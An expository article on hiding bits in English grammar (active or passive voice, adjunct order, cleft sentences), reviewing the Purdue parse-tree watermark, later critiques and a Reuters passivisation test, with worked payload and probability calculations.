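# Hiding information in voice, clause order and cleft sentences

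## How a grammatical choice can carry a bit

Linguistic steganography is the practice of hiding a message in ordinary prose so that only the intended reader knows it is there. One branch hides the message in grammar. English often lets a writer make the same statement in two ways, such as the active "The nurse opened the window" and the passive "The window was opened by the nurse". A set of forms that say nearly the same thing is called an alternation. If two people agree beforehand that the active means 0 and the passive means 1, each sentence in their letters that could take either form can carry one binary digit, or bit.

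The usual framing of the problem comes from Gustavus Simmons, who in 1984 imagined two prisoners planning an escape. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) retells the story. The prisoners can communicate only through a warden, who reads everything and will cut them off and punish them if anything looks odd. The prisoners are the sender and the receiver, and the warden is the observer. Encryption alone does not help them, because scrambled letters look suspicious. The sender therefore alters an innocent text, called the cover text, using a secret key that the receiver also holds. Formally, a scheme consists of three algorithms, the first of which makes the key. The second takes the key, the message and the earlier correspondence, and returns a text to send. The third takes the key, that text and the same correspondence, and returns the message.

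A watermark can use the same methods to record who owns a text or where it came from, and the owner may not mind if everybody knows that the hidden bits are there. According to Yan and colleagues, an opponent of steganography tries to find out whether a text contains anything hidden, while an opponent of a watermark tries to alter or remove it without doing much damage to the text. A cluster of strange passives can therefore expose a prisoner's secret message, but a publisher who has marked a novel worries more that a copy editor will turn the passives back into actives.

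### Layout, synonyms, structure and generation

Grammar is one of several places to hide bits in a text. The oldest methods hide them in the layout, using word spacing, fonts or invisible characters. These methods leave the wording alone, but copying and pasting the text can erase the bits, as can printing it and scanning it with character recognition. Other methods swap synonyms, but a program that replaces "bank" has to know whether the text is about money or a river, and it can use only words that have a good substitute in that context.

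Topkara, Taskiran and Delp (2005), in *Natural Language Watermarking*, expected changes to sentence structure to last better than changes to single words. They argued by analogy with image watermarking, where a mark in the visually important parts of a picture outlasts one in its least significant bits. The analogy holds only as long as nobody rewrites the sentences. An editor who dislikes the passive can erase a bit without suspecting it was there. The other drawback is capacity, because a sentence may contain several words that a synonym scheme can use but often offers only one structural choice.

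The newest family of methods needs no cover text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the method uses the secret bits to choose among them. Because every position offers a choice, these methods can hide far more bits than any alteration of an existing text. Some also leave the model's probabilities unchanged, so an observer who compares the result with the model's ordinary output can do no better than guess. Yan and colleagues, who cover 148 methods of all kinds, point out that no such guarantee has been proved for methods that alter a text. Grammar remains of interest mainly where the text already exists and its content has to stay the same, as with a book or a report.

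### The alternations

The table shows the alternations that matter most here. An adjunct is an optional phrase or clause, often of time, place or reason, that writers can frequently move from one end of a sentence to the other. A cleft splits a sentence in two to stress one part of it.

| Alternation | One form | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Voice (active or passive) | The storm damaged the bridge. | The bridge was damaged by the storm. |
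| Adverbial clause first or last | When the rain stopped, the crew went out. | The crew went out when the rain stopped. |
| Other adjunct first or last | On Friday the council met. | The council met on Friday. |
| Plain sentence or *it*-cleft | Ann found the key. | It was Ann who found the key. |
| Plain sentence or *wh*-cleft | The team needs a new pump. | What the team needs is a new pump. |

Topkara and colleagues list eight common transformations, including one that turns "A unicorn is in the garden" into "There is a unicorn in the garden". They add a group that depends on the verb, such as the switch between "spray paint on a wall" and "spray a wall with paint".

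### Three bits in three sentences

Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed that an active sentence means 0 and a passive sentence means 1, and the message is 1, 0, 1. The cover text reads: "The nurse opened the window. A gust scattered the papers. The porter closed the door." The sender makes the first and third sentences passive: "The window was opened by the nurse. A gust scattered the papers. The door was closed by the porter." The receiver reads the sequence passive, active, passive as 1, 0, 1.

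A program does the same work in these steps:

1. A parser, which is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence and usually draws it as a tree, finds the subject ("the nurse"), the verb ("opened") and the object ("the window").
2. The program tests whether the alternation applies. Here it does, because the verb has an object that can become a subject, and the sentence therefore counts as a carrier sentence.
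3. The program compares the form with the next bit. The form is active and the bit is 1, so it transforms the tree. The object becomes the subject, the old subject goes into a phrase with "by", and a form of "be" takes over the tense.
4. A generator turns the new tree back into a sentence. It also has to repair the details: "She opened the windows" must come out as "The windows were opened by her", with a plural verb and a different pronoun.
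5. The receiver parses the text that arrives, applies the same test, and reads one bit from each carrier sentence.

Topkara and colleagues compare this approach with machine translation, where a program can parse a sentence, change the parse by fixed rules and generate a new sentence from the result. The first scheme to use parse trees, a 2001 watermark from Purdue University, tied bits to grammatical forms less directly.

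If the sender encrypts the message first, its bits look random, so about half the carrier sentences will already have the right form and the other half will need changing. Roughly half the carriers then end up passive, however many were passive in the cover text, and an observer can compare that proportion with ordinary prose.

Because the receiver never sees the cover text, the test in step 2 must give the same answer for both forms of a sentence. The sender must therefore also treat sentences that were already passive in the cover text as carriers. Otherwise, the receiver will read a bit that the sender never wrote.

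If the receiver's parser mistakes a passive for an active, one bit comes out wrong. If it misses a carrier sentence, every later bit moves up one place, so that without its first sentence the message 1, 0, 1 arrives as 0, 1. Sender and receiver then no longer agree on which sentence carries which bit, which is called a loss of synchronisation. The risk was considerable when this work began. The best of the freely available parsers that Topkara and colleagues tabulated in 2005 had an accuracy of 90.1 per cent. Some sentences are hard even for a good parser. "The car was parked by the river" looks like a passive with an agent, but "by the river" says where the car was parked. The sender can catch many such errors by running the receiver's program on the finished text and rewording any sentence that gives the wrong result.

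A text's payload measures how much it can hold, as the number of hidden bits divided by the total number of sentences. The three sentences above have a payload of 1. Adding "The patient slept", which cannot be turned into a passive, lowers the payload to 3/4. Counting every sentence lets a sender work out how long the text must be. A 128-bit message takes 171 sentences at 0.75 bits per sentence and 1,280 at 0.1.

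A sentence with more than two forms can hold more than one bit. If sentence *i* has *kᵢ* usable forms, it can hold at most log₂ *kᵢ* bits, and the greatest possible payload of a text of *N* sentences is

(log₂ *k₁* + log₂ *k₂* + … + log₂ *k_N*) / *N*.

A sentence with only one form carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. "When the rain stopped, the mayor opened the bridge" has four forms, since the "when" clause can come first or last and the main clause can be active or passive, so it carries two bits. A sentence with three forms has a capacity of about 1.58 bits, but on its own it can encode only one whole bit. Two such sentences have nine combinations, and eight of these are enough to encode three bits.

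### Sentences that cannot carry a bit

The voice alternation normally needs a verb with an object, which rules out sentences with intransitive verbs, such as "The patient slept". Some verbs that call for a particular preposition also allow the passive, but others do not. Huddleston and Pullum (2005), in the chapter *Information packaging in the clause* of *A Student's Introduction to English Grammar*, accept "The matter is being looked into" but reject "Some old letters were come across". A program therefore needs a list of which of these verbs allow the passive.

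Some sentences with an object still have no passive, such as "Max lacks tact" and "The town boasts a great beach". "Hold" is harder for a program to handle because the restriction applies to only one of its senses. The passive works when tape holds something in place, but nobody says that three litres are held by a jug.

To turn a passive sentence such as "Mistakes were made" into an active one, the program would have to invent a subject, because the sentence names no agent. Huddleston and Pullum call such sentences short passives and report that they are much more common than long passives, which include a "by" phrase. Most passives already in a cover text are therefore unusable for this purpose, and both the parser and the test must skip them.

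Clefts seem to offer more choices. A writer can turn "Sue introduced Jim to Pat" into three *it*-clefts, stressing Sue, Jim or Pat. With the plain sentence, that makes four forms, which can in principle carry two bits. But not every part of a sentence can be clefted. The *wh*-cleft does not accept a person in the stressed position ("Who introduced Jim to Pat was Sue" is not normal modern English). Some *wh*-clefts also have no plain counterpart. "What I object to is that he lied" would become "I object to that he lied", which is ungrammatical. The receiver must also work out whether a sentence is a cleft. "It was the song that impressed them" is a cleft if the question was what impressed them, but if somebody asked why the band chose that recording, "it" is an ordinary pronoun and the sentence is not a cleft.

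Adjuncts move more freely, which makes them attractive, but they still need checking because moving one can change the meaning. "She answered honestly" describes the answer, while "Honestly, she answered" comments on the whole statement. Moving a clause can also change who a pronoun refers to. If a program moves the first clause of "Before Ann left, she locked the door" to the end, it produces "She locked the door before Ann left", where "she" is somebody else. When the main clause is negative, moving a reason can remove a meaning. "He didn't resign because he was ill" may mean that he resigned for some other reason, but "Because he was ill, he didn't resign" cannot.

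### Why the two forms are not free variants

Free variants are forms that a writer can exchange anywhere without effect. If active and passive were free variants, hiding bits in the choice between them would take effort but have no other drawback. The two usually have the same truth conditions, meaning that one is true whenever the other is. If the police arrested her son, then her son was arrested by the police. But they differ in the order and prominence of the information, which Huddleston and Pullum call information packaging.

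English writers prefer subjects that refer to something the reader already knows about. "I was attacked by a dog in the park" is often better than "A dog attacked me in the park", since the speaker is familiar and the dog is new. The passive sounds very unnatural in "A tie was bought by me", where the tie is new and the speaker is familiar. Huddleston and Pullum's rule is that a passive does not normally have a new subject when the phrase with "by" refers to something old. In Birner's more general version, when a construction reverses the order of two participants, the one that now comes first must be at least as familiar as the other.

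A program that checks only whether a verb has an object will produce the sentence about the tie, which the warden can notice without statistics. The program can also test for familiarity, but then it has to look at earlier sentences, and the receiver has to get the same result from the altered text. Each sentence that fails the test also reduces the number of carriers by one.

The position of a clause has a similar but milder effect. "The shop closed because the owner died" suits a reader who knows the shop closed and wonders why. "Because the owner died, the shop closed" starts from the death and presents the closure as news. Both are good English, and swapping one for the other once will rarely attract attention. In a longer passage, repeated swaps may begin to present the wrong information as news.

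Clefts also take part of their content for granted. "It was Ann who found the key" presupposes that somebody found it and asserts only that it was Ann. The presupposition normally remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. *Presupposition* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?", which both still suggest that somebody stole the tarts.

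A negative sentence and its cleft can differ in meaning. "Sue didn't introduce Jim to Pat" is true if Sue introduced him to nobody, but "It wasn't to Pat that Sue introduced Jim" conveys that she did introduce him to someone. By a classic definition that goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, a sentence is true or false only if what it presupposes is true. If Sue introduced Jim to nobody, the cleft is therefore neither true nor false by that definition, and the program has replaced a true sentence with one that has no truth value.

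Even a positive cleft needs a suitable context. Usually the reader can already supply the presupposed part, although Huddleston and Pullum also give an example in which a cleft introduces new information about the people who taught settlers to farm. A program also can't treat different kinds of cleft as interchangeable. *Cleft constructions in discourse* (Delin, 1990) reports a study of clefts from natural speech and writing, which found marked differences between *it*-clefts, *wh*-clefts and reversed *wh*-clefts ("A new pump is what the team needs") in stress, presupposition and the contexts that suit them.

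Changing a sentence from active to passive can change its truth conditions if it contains a quantifier, a word such as "every", "many" or "two". In a society with thousands of members, half of whom read the annual report, "Many members did not read the report" is true. Its passive, "The report was not read by many members", most naturally means that few members read it, which is false. This happens because a negative tends to take scope over a quantifier that follows it, and the passive puts "many" after "not".

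Switching to the passive can also shift the meaning of a sentence that has two quantifiers and no negative. Norvin Richards, lecturing at MIT, compared "Everyone in this room speaks two languages" with "Two languages are spoken by everyone in this room". To him, the passive suggested that everyone speaks the same two languages, though he thought it might also mean that each person is bilingual.

In *Experiments Reveal that Scope is Not Frozen in English Double Object Constructions*, Bruening (2019) found that changing only the voice of a sentence, from active to passive, reversed the majority reading. He gave 76 participants short texts, each with a question and two possible answers. One text began "There were five drinks and a visitor poured every drink", and the question was how many visitors there were. For active sentences of this pattern, 30.3 per cent of the answers were of the "five"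 kind, with a different visitor for each drink. For passives like "every drink was poured by a visitor", after the same opening, the figure was 75.0 per cent.

When "every" was in the active subject, changing the voice made almost no difference to the reading. All the participants took "every visitor poured a drink" to involve several drinks, and 97.4 per cent took "a drink was poured by every visitor" the same way. This is hard to reconcile with Noam Chomsky's 1957 claim that a passive allows only the reading that follows its word order, which Katz and Postal disputed in 1964. The result also differs from what Richards's example suggests, though his sentence has "two" where these have "a", and the opening words about five visitors may have led people to think of five drinks.

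Bruening's paper is a draft, and each participant saw only one sentence of each type, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But a second experiment in the paper had a similar result. Participants had only to say whether a sentence could be true of a picture in which, for instance, each girl had caught a different rabbit. For sentences like "A girl caught every rabbit", 72.5 per cent said it could, compared with 97.1 per cent for their passives. Since a linguist and a panel of readers can disagree about which sentences are safe to change, the simplest precaution for a sender is to leave unchanged any sentence that has two quantifiers, or a quantifier and a negative.

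## The Purdue parse-tree watermark of 2001

The computer scientist Mikhail Atallah and the English professor Victor Raskin, both at Purdue University, developed the first watermark to use parse trees with several colleagues. Purdue News' *Purdue team develops watermark to protect electronic documents* (2001) gives an example in which "Ships in the vicinity may provide some additional assistance" becomes "Some additional assistance may be provided by the ships in the vicinity". The added "the" before "ships" changes the meaning from any ships that happen to be nearby to particular ships.

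Unlike the simple active-passive code, the Purdue scheme gives no construction a fixed value. The bits depend on the shape of the whole tree and on a secret key, so someone who notices a passive can't tell which bit it encodes, or whether it encodes one at all. The group intended the scheme for long reports, directives and manuals, because their readers tolerate small changes of style more readily than fiction readers do.

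### From a tree to a string of bits

The key is a large prime number *p*, which only the owner of the text knows. Topkara, Topkara and Atallah (2006), in *Words Are Not Enough*, summarise how the program turns a sentence into bits:

1. A parser draws the tree of the sentence. Each word or phrase in the tree is a node, and the node at the top, which stands for the whole sentence, is the root.
2. The program numbers the nodes in pre-order, which means that it numbers each node before the nodes below it and works from left to right. The root gets the label 1.
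3. The program computes H(*p*), where H is a one-way hash function: a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It replaces each label *j* with 1 if *j* + H(*p*) is a quadratic residue modulo *p*, and with 0 if it is not.
4. The program reads off the bits in post-order, taking each node after the nodes below it. The result is the sentence's bit string, B.

A quadratic residue modulo *p* is a number, not a multiple of *p*, that leaves the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by *p*. If *p* is 11, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 leave the remainders 1, 4, 9, 5 and 3, and larger squares add no other non-zero remainders. Half of the ten non-zero remainders are residues. The same is true of any odd prime, so the rule produces about as many ones as zeros. With a large prime, the pattern is hard to predict without the key.

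This example uses the sentence "Ann found keys", with *p* = 11 and a hash H(*p*) that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. A simple parse tree for the sentence has five nodes.

| Node | Label *j* | *j* + 2 | Residue modulo 11? | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 1 | 3 | yes | 1 |
| Ann | 2 | 4 | yes | 1 |
| Verb phrase ("found keys") | 3 | 5 | yes | 1 |
| found | 4 | 6 | no | 0 |
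| keys | 5 | 7 | no | 0 |

A post-order traversal visits "Ann", "found", "keys", the verb phrase and finally the root, which gives B = 10011. If the key were 13 and the remainder still 2, the same sentence would give 10001. Replacing "found" with "located" doesn't change the string, because it depends on the branches of the tree, not the words at their ends.

Changing the construction alters the string. In "Keys were found by Ann", the verb phrase contains "were", "found" and a prepositional phrase with two nodes of its own. The cleft adds "it", "was" and a relative clause.

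| Sentence | Nodes | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann found keys | 5 | 10011 |
| Keys were found by Ann | 8 | 10010011 |
| It was Ann who found keys | 10 | 1001010011 |

Label 9 of the cleft gives 11, a multiple of *p*, which counts as 0 here. If the owner needs a 0 in fifth place, either the passive or the cleft will do. But all three strings begin with 1001, so neither change helps if the owner needs a different bit in one of the first four places. The last bit can't change, since it always belongs to the root. Moving an adjunct renumbers the nodes it passes. "Yesterday Ann found keys" gives 110001, while "Ann found keys yesterday" gives 100101, though both have the same words and number of nodes.

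The scheme's main transformations were adjunct movement, clefting and passivisation, and the program could combine them. *Semantic Watermarking of Plain Text*, a student paper by Jampana, adds another transformation, inserting nearly empty phrases such as "generally speaking", "basically" and "it seems that". This increases the number of possible trees, but repeating "basically" throughout a manual's instructions will soon annoy readers.

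### Finding the sentences that carry the mark

The program gives each sentence a secret rank, *d* = H(B) XOR H(*p*). XOR compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The sentences with the lowest ranks become markers, and the sentence after each marker carries part of the watermark.

Suppose that H(*p*) is 13, or 1101 in binary, which leaves the remainder 2 that the example above requires. With invented hash values for a text of five sentences, the ranking might look like this:

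| Place in text | H(B) | Rank *d* | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 | 1011 = 11 | none |
| 2 | 1001 | 0100 = 4 | marker for the next sentence |
| 3 | 0010 | 1111 = 15 | carries the second bit |
| 4 | 1100 | 0001 = 1 | marker for the next sentence |
| 5 | 0000 | 1101 = 13 | carries the first bit |

The watermark starts in sentence 5 and continues in sentence 3. To read it, the owner parses the marked text, repeats the ranking with the key and looks at the sentences that follow the markers. The owner doesn't need the original text.

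Atallah, Raskin and colleagues (2002), in *Natural Language Watermarking and Tamperproofing*, explain why a marker sentence only points to another sentence, the carrier, and can't hold the bits itself. Inserting bits would change the marker's tree and therefore its rank, so it would almost certainly stop being a marker. Changing a carrier alters its rank too, so the program has to make sure that the new tree doesn't rank among the markers.

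Each carrier held one bit and needed a marker, so the payload could not exceed 0.5 bits per sentence. In practice it had to be much lower, because the watermark is safe only if markers and carriers make up a small part of the text. If they make up a tenth of it, the payload is 0.05 bits per sentence, and a 128-bit watermark requires a text of 2,560 sentences.

### Why more bits need many more trees

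In their 2002 account of the scheme, Atallah and colleagues take the bits from a keyed hash, which depends on both the tree and the secret key. This avoids the problem of strings that begin alike, since even a small change to the tree changes the hash unpredictably. But the program can't work backwards from the required bits to a suitable tree, so it has to transform the sentence, compute the hash and check whether the bits are right.

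The chance that a given tree produces *k* particular bits is 1 in 2*ᵏ*, so the program has to try about 2*ᵏ* trees on average. That means two trees for one bit, 16 for four bits and 256 for eight. If a sentence has only *t* forms, the chance that none of them fits is

(1 − 2⁻*ᵏ*)*ᵗ*.

When a sentence has four forms, the program fails about 6 per cent of the time if the sentence must carry one bit and 77 per cent of the time if it must carry four. Even with 16 forms, it fails 36 per cent of the time for four bits. This method is much less efficient than a fixed code, in which a sentence with four forms always carries two bits, but nobody can read the code from the grammar without the key.

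According to Jampana's description of the 2001 procedure, when the program fails on a sentence, it moves on to another. The person reading the watermark then needs a way to recognise the skipped sentence. The 2002 version solves this problem by reserving one bit in each sentence as a signal.

There is little evidence of how well the prototype worked. Atallah and colleagues reported in 2002 that their system had put a test watermark into texts of 12 to 36 sentences, using three to six transformations per text, each of which took 3 to 8 milliseconds. They called these figures very preliminary. The online demonstration they cite appears to be of the 2002 version, so the figures may not reflect how the 2001 program performed. They also did not report how many of the changed sentences were still good English. The group did not publish a larger test, on 1,804 sentences from Reuters, until 2006.

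### Can translation damage the mark?

Edits that preserve a text's meaning can damage a watermark in its syntax, although the group claimed in 2001 that no such edit could, not even translation into another language. The program embeds a bit by making an edit that is supposed to preserve the meaning, such as turning an active clause into a passive one. If such edits could not affect the bits, the program could not write any. An editor who turns the passive clause back into an active one restores the old tree and its bits.

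Translation does even more damage, because another language may need extra words or a different order in almost every sentence. German might express "Ann found keys" as "Ann hat Schlüssel gefunden", which adds a verb. The changed trees would alter both the ranking and the carriers, so the owner would look for the watermark in the wrong sentences. Synonym substitution is a fairer test of the 2001 scheme, and the claim holds for it as long as the new word fits into the same tree.

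The claim about translation makes more sense for a watermark in meaning, and accounts differ on whether the 2001 scheme was of that kind. Jampana says it used text-meaning representations, which are formal descriptions of the events and things a text talks about. Purdue News reported at the time that the prototype used syntax and that a future version would use meaning. Atallah and colleagues also say that their earlier scheme manipulated syntactic trees, and the 2006 account agrees. Their account is more reliable than Jampana's because they built the scheme. The 2001 promise about translation thus seems to have described the system they were planning more than the one they had.

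The planned version appeared in 2002. Its tree for "The EU ministers will tax aviation fuel" has the act of stating something at the root. The event of taxing is below that, with the ministers as agent and the fuel as theme (the thing taxed). "Aviation fuel will be taxed by the EU ministers" has the same agent and theme, so it should produce the same tree. A French translation should too, if the program can analyse French well enough to recover the meaning.

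But if switching to the passive leaves the tree alone, it can no longer carry a bit. The 2002 program has to change what individual sentences say and rely on the rest of the text to keep the overall meaning intact. It does this in three ways:

- Pruning removes information that appears elsewhere. In a news report about the war in Afghanistan, the program might drop the name of the country from a later sentence.
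- Grafting copies information from one sentence to another. In the group's example, a sentence about spy planes flying over Afghanistan gains the words "which they are attacking".
- Substitution uses a database of facts. "Afghanistan" becomes "the country ruled by Mullah Mohammed Omar".

These edits are riskier than a change of voice. A reader could easily take "they" in the grafted clause to mean the planes, although the information came from a sentence about the United States. The description of Afghanistan was correct when the article appeared in November 2001 but out of date within weeks.

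The advantage is greater capacity. If a sentence offers *t* ways to change each of *r* references to things mentioned elsewhere, Atallah and colleagues count *tʳ* possible versions, compared with *t* under the syntactic scheme. Three ways and five references give 243 versions instead of three, which cuts the chance of failing to embed four bits from 82 per cent to less than one in a million. The group put the capacity of a typical carrier at about eight bits, but used four in practice and reserved one of those to signal that the sentence carries part of the watermark.

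The signal also makes markers unnecessary, so even a short news report can hold a watermark. For *n* sentences with *b* bits each, including the signal, the expected number of watermark bits is

*n*(*b* − 1)(1 − (1 − 2⁻*ᵇ*)*ᵗ*),

where *t* now stands for the total number of versions of each sentence. Twenty sentences with 243 versions each can hold almost 60 bits at *b* = 4. With three versions each, they hold about 11. The price of doing without markers is that the bits follow the order of the text, and anyone who moves a few sentences around can scramble them.

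All of this depends on a program that can reliably work out meaning. Atallah and colleagues wrote that programs could very reliably detect co-reference, where two expressions refer to the same thing. Three years later, Topkara and colleagues, also at Purdue, counted this among the hardest tasks in language processing. They also knew of no fully implemented semantic parser, the program needed to produce the trees.

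### Using the fragility of syntax

The 2002 paper also proposes a way to reveal tampering that relies on syntax being easy to disturb. The program goes through the sentences twice. On the first pass, it puts *b* bits that depend on a keyed hash of the previous sentence into each sentence's meaning tree. On the second pass, it works backwards and puts *b* bits into each syntactic tree without changing the meanings. A reader with the key can check both chains.

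If someone alters sentence *i* of *n*, the first chain misses the change with probability 2⁻*ᵇ*⁽*ⁿ*⁻*ⁱ*⁺¹⁾ and the second with probability 2⁻*ᵇⁱ*. The chance that both miss it is the product, 2⁻*ᵇ*⁽*ⁿ*⁺¹⁾. For nine sentences with two bits per pass, this is about one in a million.

The second pass works only because a program can change a sentence's syntactic tree without changing its meaning, yet the 2001 watermark was supposed to survive that kind of change. Both passes use the secret order of the sentences, which depends on their trees, but marking the text changes those trees. The paper doesn't explain how someone who has only the finished text can recover the original order.

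### What a single edit can do

Ordinary editing can damage the 2001 watermark, even without a translation or a full rewrite. A marker must stay next to its carrier. If an editor inserts a sentence between them, the owner will read that sentence instead of the carrier. In 2006, Topkara and colleagues traced this weakness to using a single feature, the tree, both to select sentences and to embed bits. Because one sentence could not serve both purposes, the scheme needed pairs, which reduced its capacity and made it vulnerable to reordering, insertions and the copying of extracts.

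They considered it a more serious weakness that a random change to any sentence has about a |M|/*n* chance of damaging a bit, where |M| is the message length and *n* the number of sentences. Jampana reports somewhat higher estimates from the 2001 paper. With *a* carriers, inserting a sentence damages the watermark with probability 2*a*/*n*, and changing a sentence's meaning or moving a block of sentences does so with probability below 3*a*/*n*.

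The factors of two and three come from the number of ways each edit can damage the watermark. A new sentence can separate a marker from its carrier or rank low enough to become a marker itself, each with a probability of about *a*/*n*. A changed sentence may have been a marker or a carrier, or it may become a marker. Moving a block creates three new joins between sentences, and a marker may have been separated from its carrier at any of them.

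For 20 carriers in a text of 1,000 sentences, the simple estimate gives each edit a 2 per cent chance of damaging the watermark. After 50 independent edits, the watermark has about a 36 per cent chance of being intact. At 6 per cent per edit, the upper limit in the 2001 estimates, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. With the same ratio of carriers to sentences, a 128-bit watermark would take 6,400 sentences, so the scheme suits long texts such as manuals better than short ones such as memos.

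An edit can also do more than damage a bit. If it removes one marker from the low end of the ranking, the next sentence in the ranking takes its place and the owner loses synchronisation. Error-correcting codes, which add spare bits so that a reader can repair mistakes, can help, but they use up more of an already small payload.

Changing the parser can cause the same trouble even if nobody edits the text. If the new parser adds one node near the start of each tree, the labels of all later nodes change, and so do the strings and ranks. The owner must therefore keep the original parser as carefully as the key. In their 2006 paper, Topkara and colleagues proposed a replacement, and one of their aims was to avoid depending on a particular set of language tools. They also objected that the earlier work needed full semantic parsing, but this objection applies much more strongly to the 2002 version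 than to a watermark in syntax.

### Gupta, Pieprzyk and Wang's alternative

*An Attack-localizing Watermarking Scheme for Natural Language Documents* (Gupta, Pieprzyk and Wang, 2006) raises three objections to the 2001 scheme: the work of parsing sentences and hashing nodes, the capacity lost to markers, and its weakness against someone who transforms many sentences. The first is the least convincing, because in the 2006 Purdue account the program hashes the key and one string per sentence, not each node separately. The loss of capacity is real, and the Purdue group had already acknowledged it. The weakness against multiple changes follows from the probabilities above.

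Gupta and colleagues also summarise the Purdue code as "He led me" for 0 and "I was led by him" for 1. This summary describes the simple code again and omits the key-dependent strings that distinguish the Purdue scheme.

Their own method stores bits in the last two binary digits of a sentence's word count, so reading the watermark requires no parse tree. "This is not so difficult to understand" has seven words, or 111 in binary. To store the bits 10, the program changes it to "Understanding this is not so difficult", which has six words, or 110. Making a sentence passive helps with only the first of the two digits. "The cops rewarded Anjali" has four words, or 100, and "Anjali was rewarded by the cops" has six, or 110.

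To limit the effect of an edit, the program stores each bit in several paragraphs and takes a majority vote. A secret permutation determines the order in which it uses the paragraphs and sentences. Gupta and colleagues calculate that if the program stores each bit μ times, the watermark survives at least μ/2 − 1 sentence insertions or deletions. The method first sorts the paragraphs by their number of sentences, which is meant to ensure that shuffling them doesn't damage the watermark at all.

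This protection is incomplete because paragraphs of equal length keep their order from the text, so swapping two of them changes the sorted list. Adding a sentence can also change the list by making one paragraph longer than the next one in it, and the damage is then no longer confined to one place.

The claim that voting makes false alarms rarer than in the Purdue scheme is also wrong. In an unmarked text with random bits, a majority vote among an odd number of copies is equally likely to give 0 or 1, so the chance of accidentally matching an *m*-bit watermark remains 2⁻*ᵐ* regardless of the number of copies.

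## Switching active and passive in 1,804 Reuters sentences

The Purdue group replaced its parse-tree watermark with a scheme that hides each bit in a pattern across many sentences. Topkara and colleagues describe the scheme in *Words Are Not Enough* and test part of a program for it on 1,804 sentences from the news agency Reuters. The program could change active sentences to passive (passivisation) and passive sentences to active (activisation). The researchers measured how often these changes worked, but did not hide a message in the sentences or try to read one back.

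### From an active sentence to its passive

The group's example is a sentence from a Reuters report of 8 January 1997, "the democratic party has denied the allegations". The program first passes the sentence to XTAG, a parser whose dictionary lists several small trees for each word, covering the different ways the word can be used. XTAG joins the small trees into the usual tree of phrases and also produces a derivation tree, which records which word's tree attached to which. The program treats the derivation tree as a dependency tree, in which each word is attached to the word it depends on.

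Before changing anything, the program checks that the sentence can become passive. Topkara (2007), in *New Designs for Improving the Efficiency and Resilience of Natural Language Watermarking*, a doctoral thesis on the same system, gives two conditions. The main verb must have XTAG's label for a transitive verb, and its "passive" feature must be negative. "Denied" meets both, so the program rewrites the dependency tree:

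| Word | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|
| denied | top of the tree | top of the tree |
| party | under "denied", as subject | under "by" |
| by | absent | under "denied" |
| allegations | under "denied", as object | under "denied", as subject |
| has | under "denied" | under "denied" |

"The" and "democratic" stay attached to "party" and move with it.

The program then converts the new tree into a deep-syntactic structure, the input format of a generator called RealPro. This format gives each word in its base form and lists the grammar separately. "Has denied" becomes the verb "deny" with the features present, perfect and passive, and "allegations" becomes "allegation" with the feature plural. WordNet, an electronic dictionary, supplies the base forms. In an intermediate version that Topkara prints, the verb is still active and has two first arguments, "by" and "allegation".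 The final version makes the verb passive and the "by" phrase its second argument.

RealPro writes "the allegations have been denied by the democratic party" from this structure. It has to add "been", and it has to change "has" to "have" because the new subject is plural. Finally, the program checks that the sentence has the required form. If several transformations produce that form, it keeps the one that distorts the text least.

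### How many sentences worked

| Transformation | Sentences it applied to | Grammatical results | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passivisation | 54 | 20 | 37% |
| Activisation | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| Both | 80 | 31 | 39% |

The thesis reports the same test but gives 24 sentences for activisation instead of 26. Either way, the program produced 31 grammatical sentences, or 1.7 per cent of the 1,804. If each held one bit under the simple active-passive code, the payload would be 0.017 bits per sentence, and a 128-bit message would take about 7,450 sentences. Even that rate assumes somebody removes the ungrammatical results and the receiver knows which sentences to skip.

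*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) lists the Purdue system among edit-based methods and gives one to two bits per sentence as an example of these methods' low payload. The Reuters test supports only about one sixtieth of a bit per sentence.

Topkara and colleagues warned against reading their figures as the maximum payload, which they had not set out to find. They had programmed only two of many possible transformations and, to make the programming easier, restricted both to a very narrow range of sentences. This probably explains why passivisation applied to only 3 per cent of the Reuters sentences, since transitive verbs are common in news reports. For other changes, such as moving an adjunct, Brian Murphy's study of 6,000 hand-parsed sentences is a better guide to what English allows. The success rate is harder to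 excuse, because even among the sentences that the program accepted, about three in five came out ungrammatical.

The choice of sentences also favoured the program. The group picked eleven publication days, including the first eight days of January 1997, and took the first 1,804 sentences that XTAG could parse. The number of sentences skipped is unknown, but an early version of the parser often failed. *XTAG system*, a 1994 account of that version, reports at least one parse for 39 per cent of 6,364 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and 75 per cent of 1,611 from IBM manuals. If the newspaper rate also held for Reuters, the 1,804 sentences would have come from about 4,600, and the 31 successes would be 0.7 per cent of that total. The 2006 test used a later version, so the true share may well be higher.

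A parse can also be wrong. The early version found an average of 7.5 parses for each *Wall Street Journal* sentence it could handle. *A Lexicalized Tree Adjoining Grammar for English*, the grammar's later documentation, describes a test in which the evaluators simply picked one of the several derivations for each sentence. They found striking differences between XTAG's dependencies and those in a standard hand-annotated collection. The passivisation program builds its new sentence from these dependencies, so a word misplaced in the tree is likely to be misplaced in the sentence.

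With more transformations, some sentences could hold several bits. Topkara's thesis applies four changes to "he said canada and britain recently rejected the idea": making the inner clause passive, moving "recently", swapping the two countries and moving "he said" to the end. If all four are independent, the sentence has 16 forms and can hold four bits. The thesis says the only well-known change to "I run every morning" is substituting a synonym, but this overlooks "Every morning I run".

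### Grammatical sentences with the wrong meaning

The program changed "presidential elections must be held by october" to "october had to hold presidential elections". It treated "by october", which gives a deadline, as the phrase that names the agent. The original is a short passive, so the program should have skipped it.

The sentence still counted as a success because the group scored only grammaticality. They said they had not excluded grammatical results whose meaning had changed, but they didn't report how many there were. At most 30 sentences are therefore usable.

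The active version makes a second error by changing "must be held", an obligation that still applies, to "had to hold", which puts the obligation in the past. It would have misreported the news even if the original had said "by the government".

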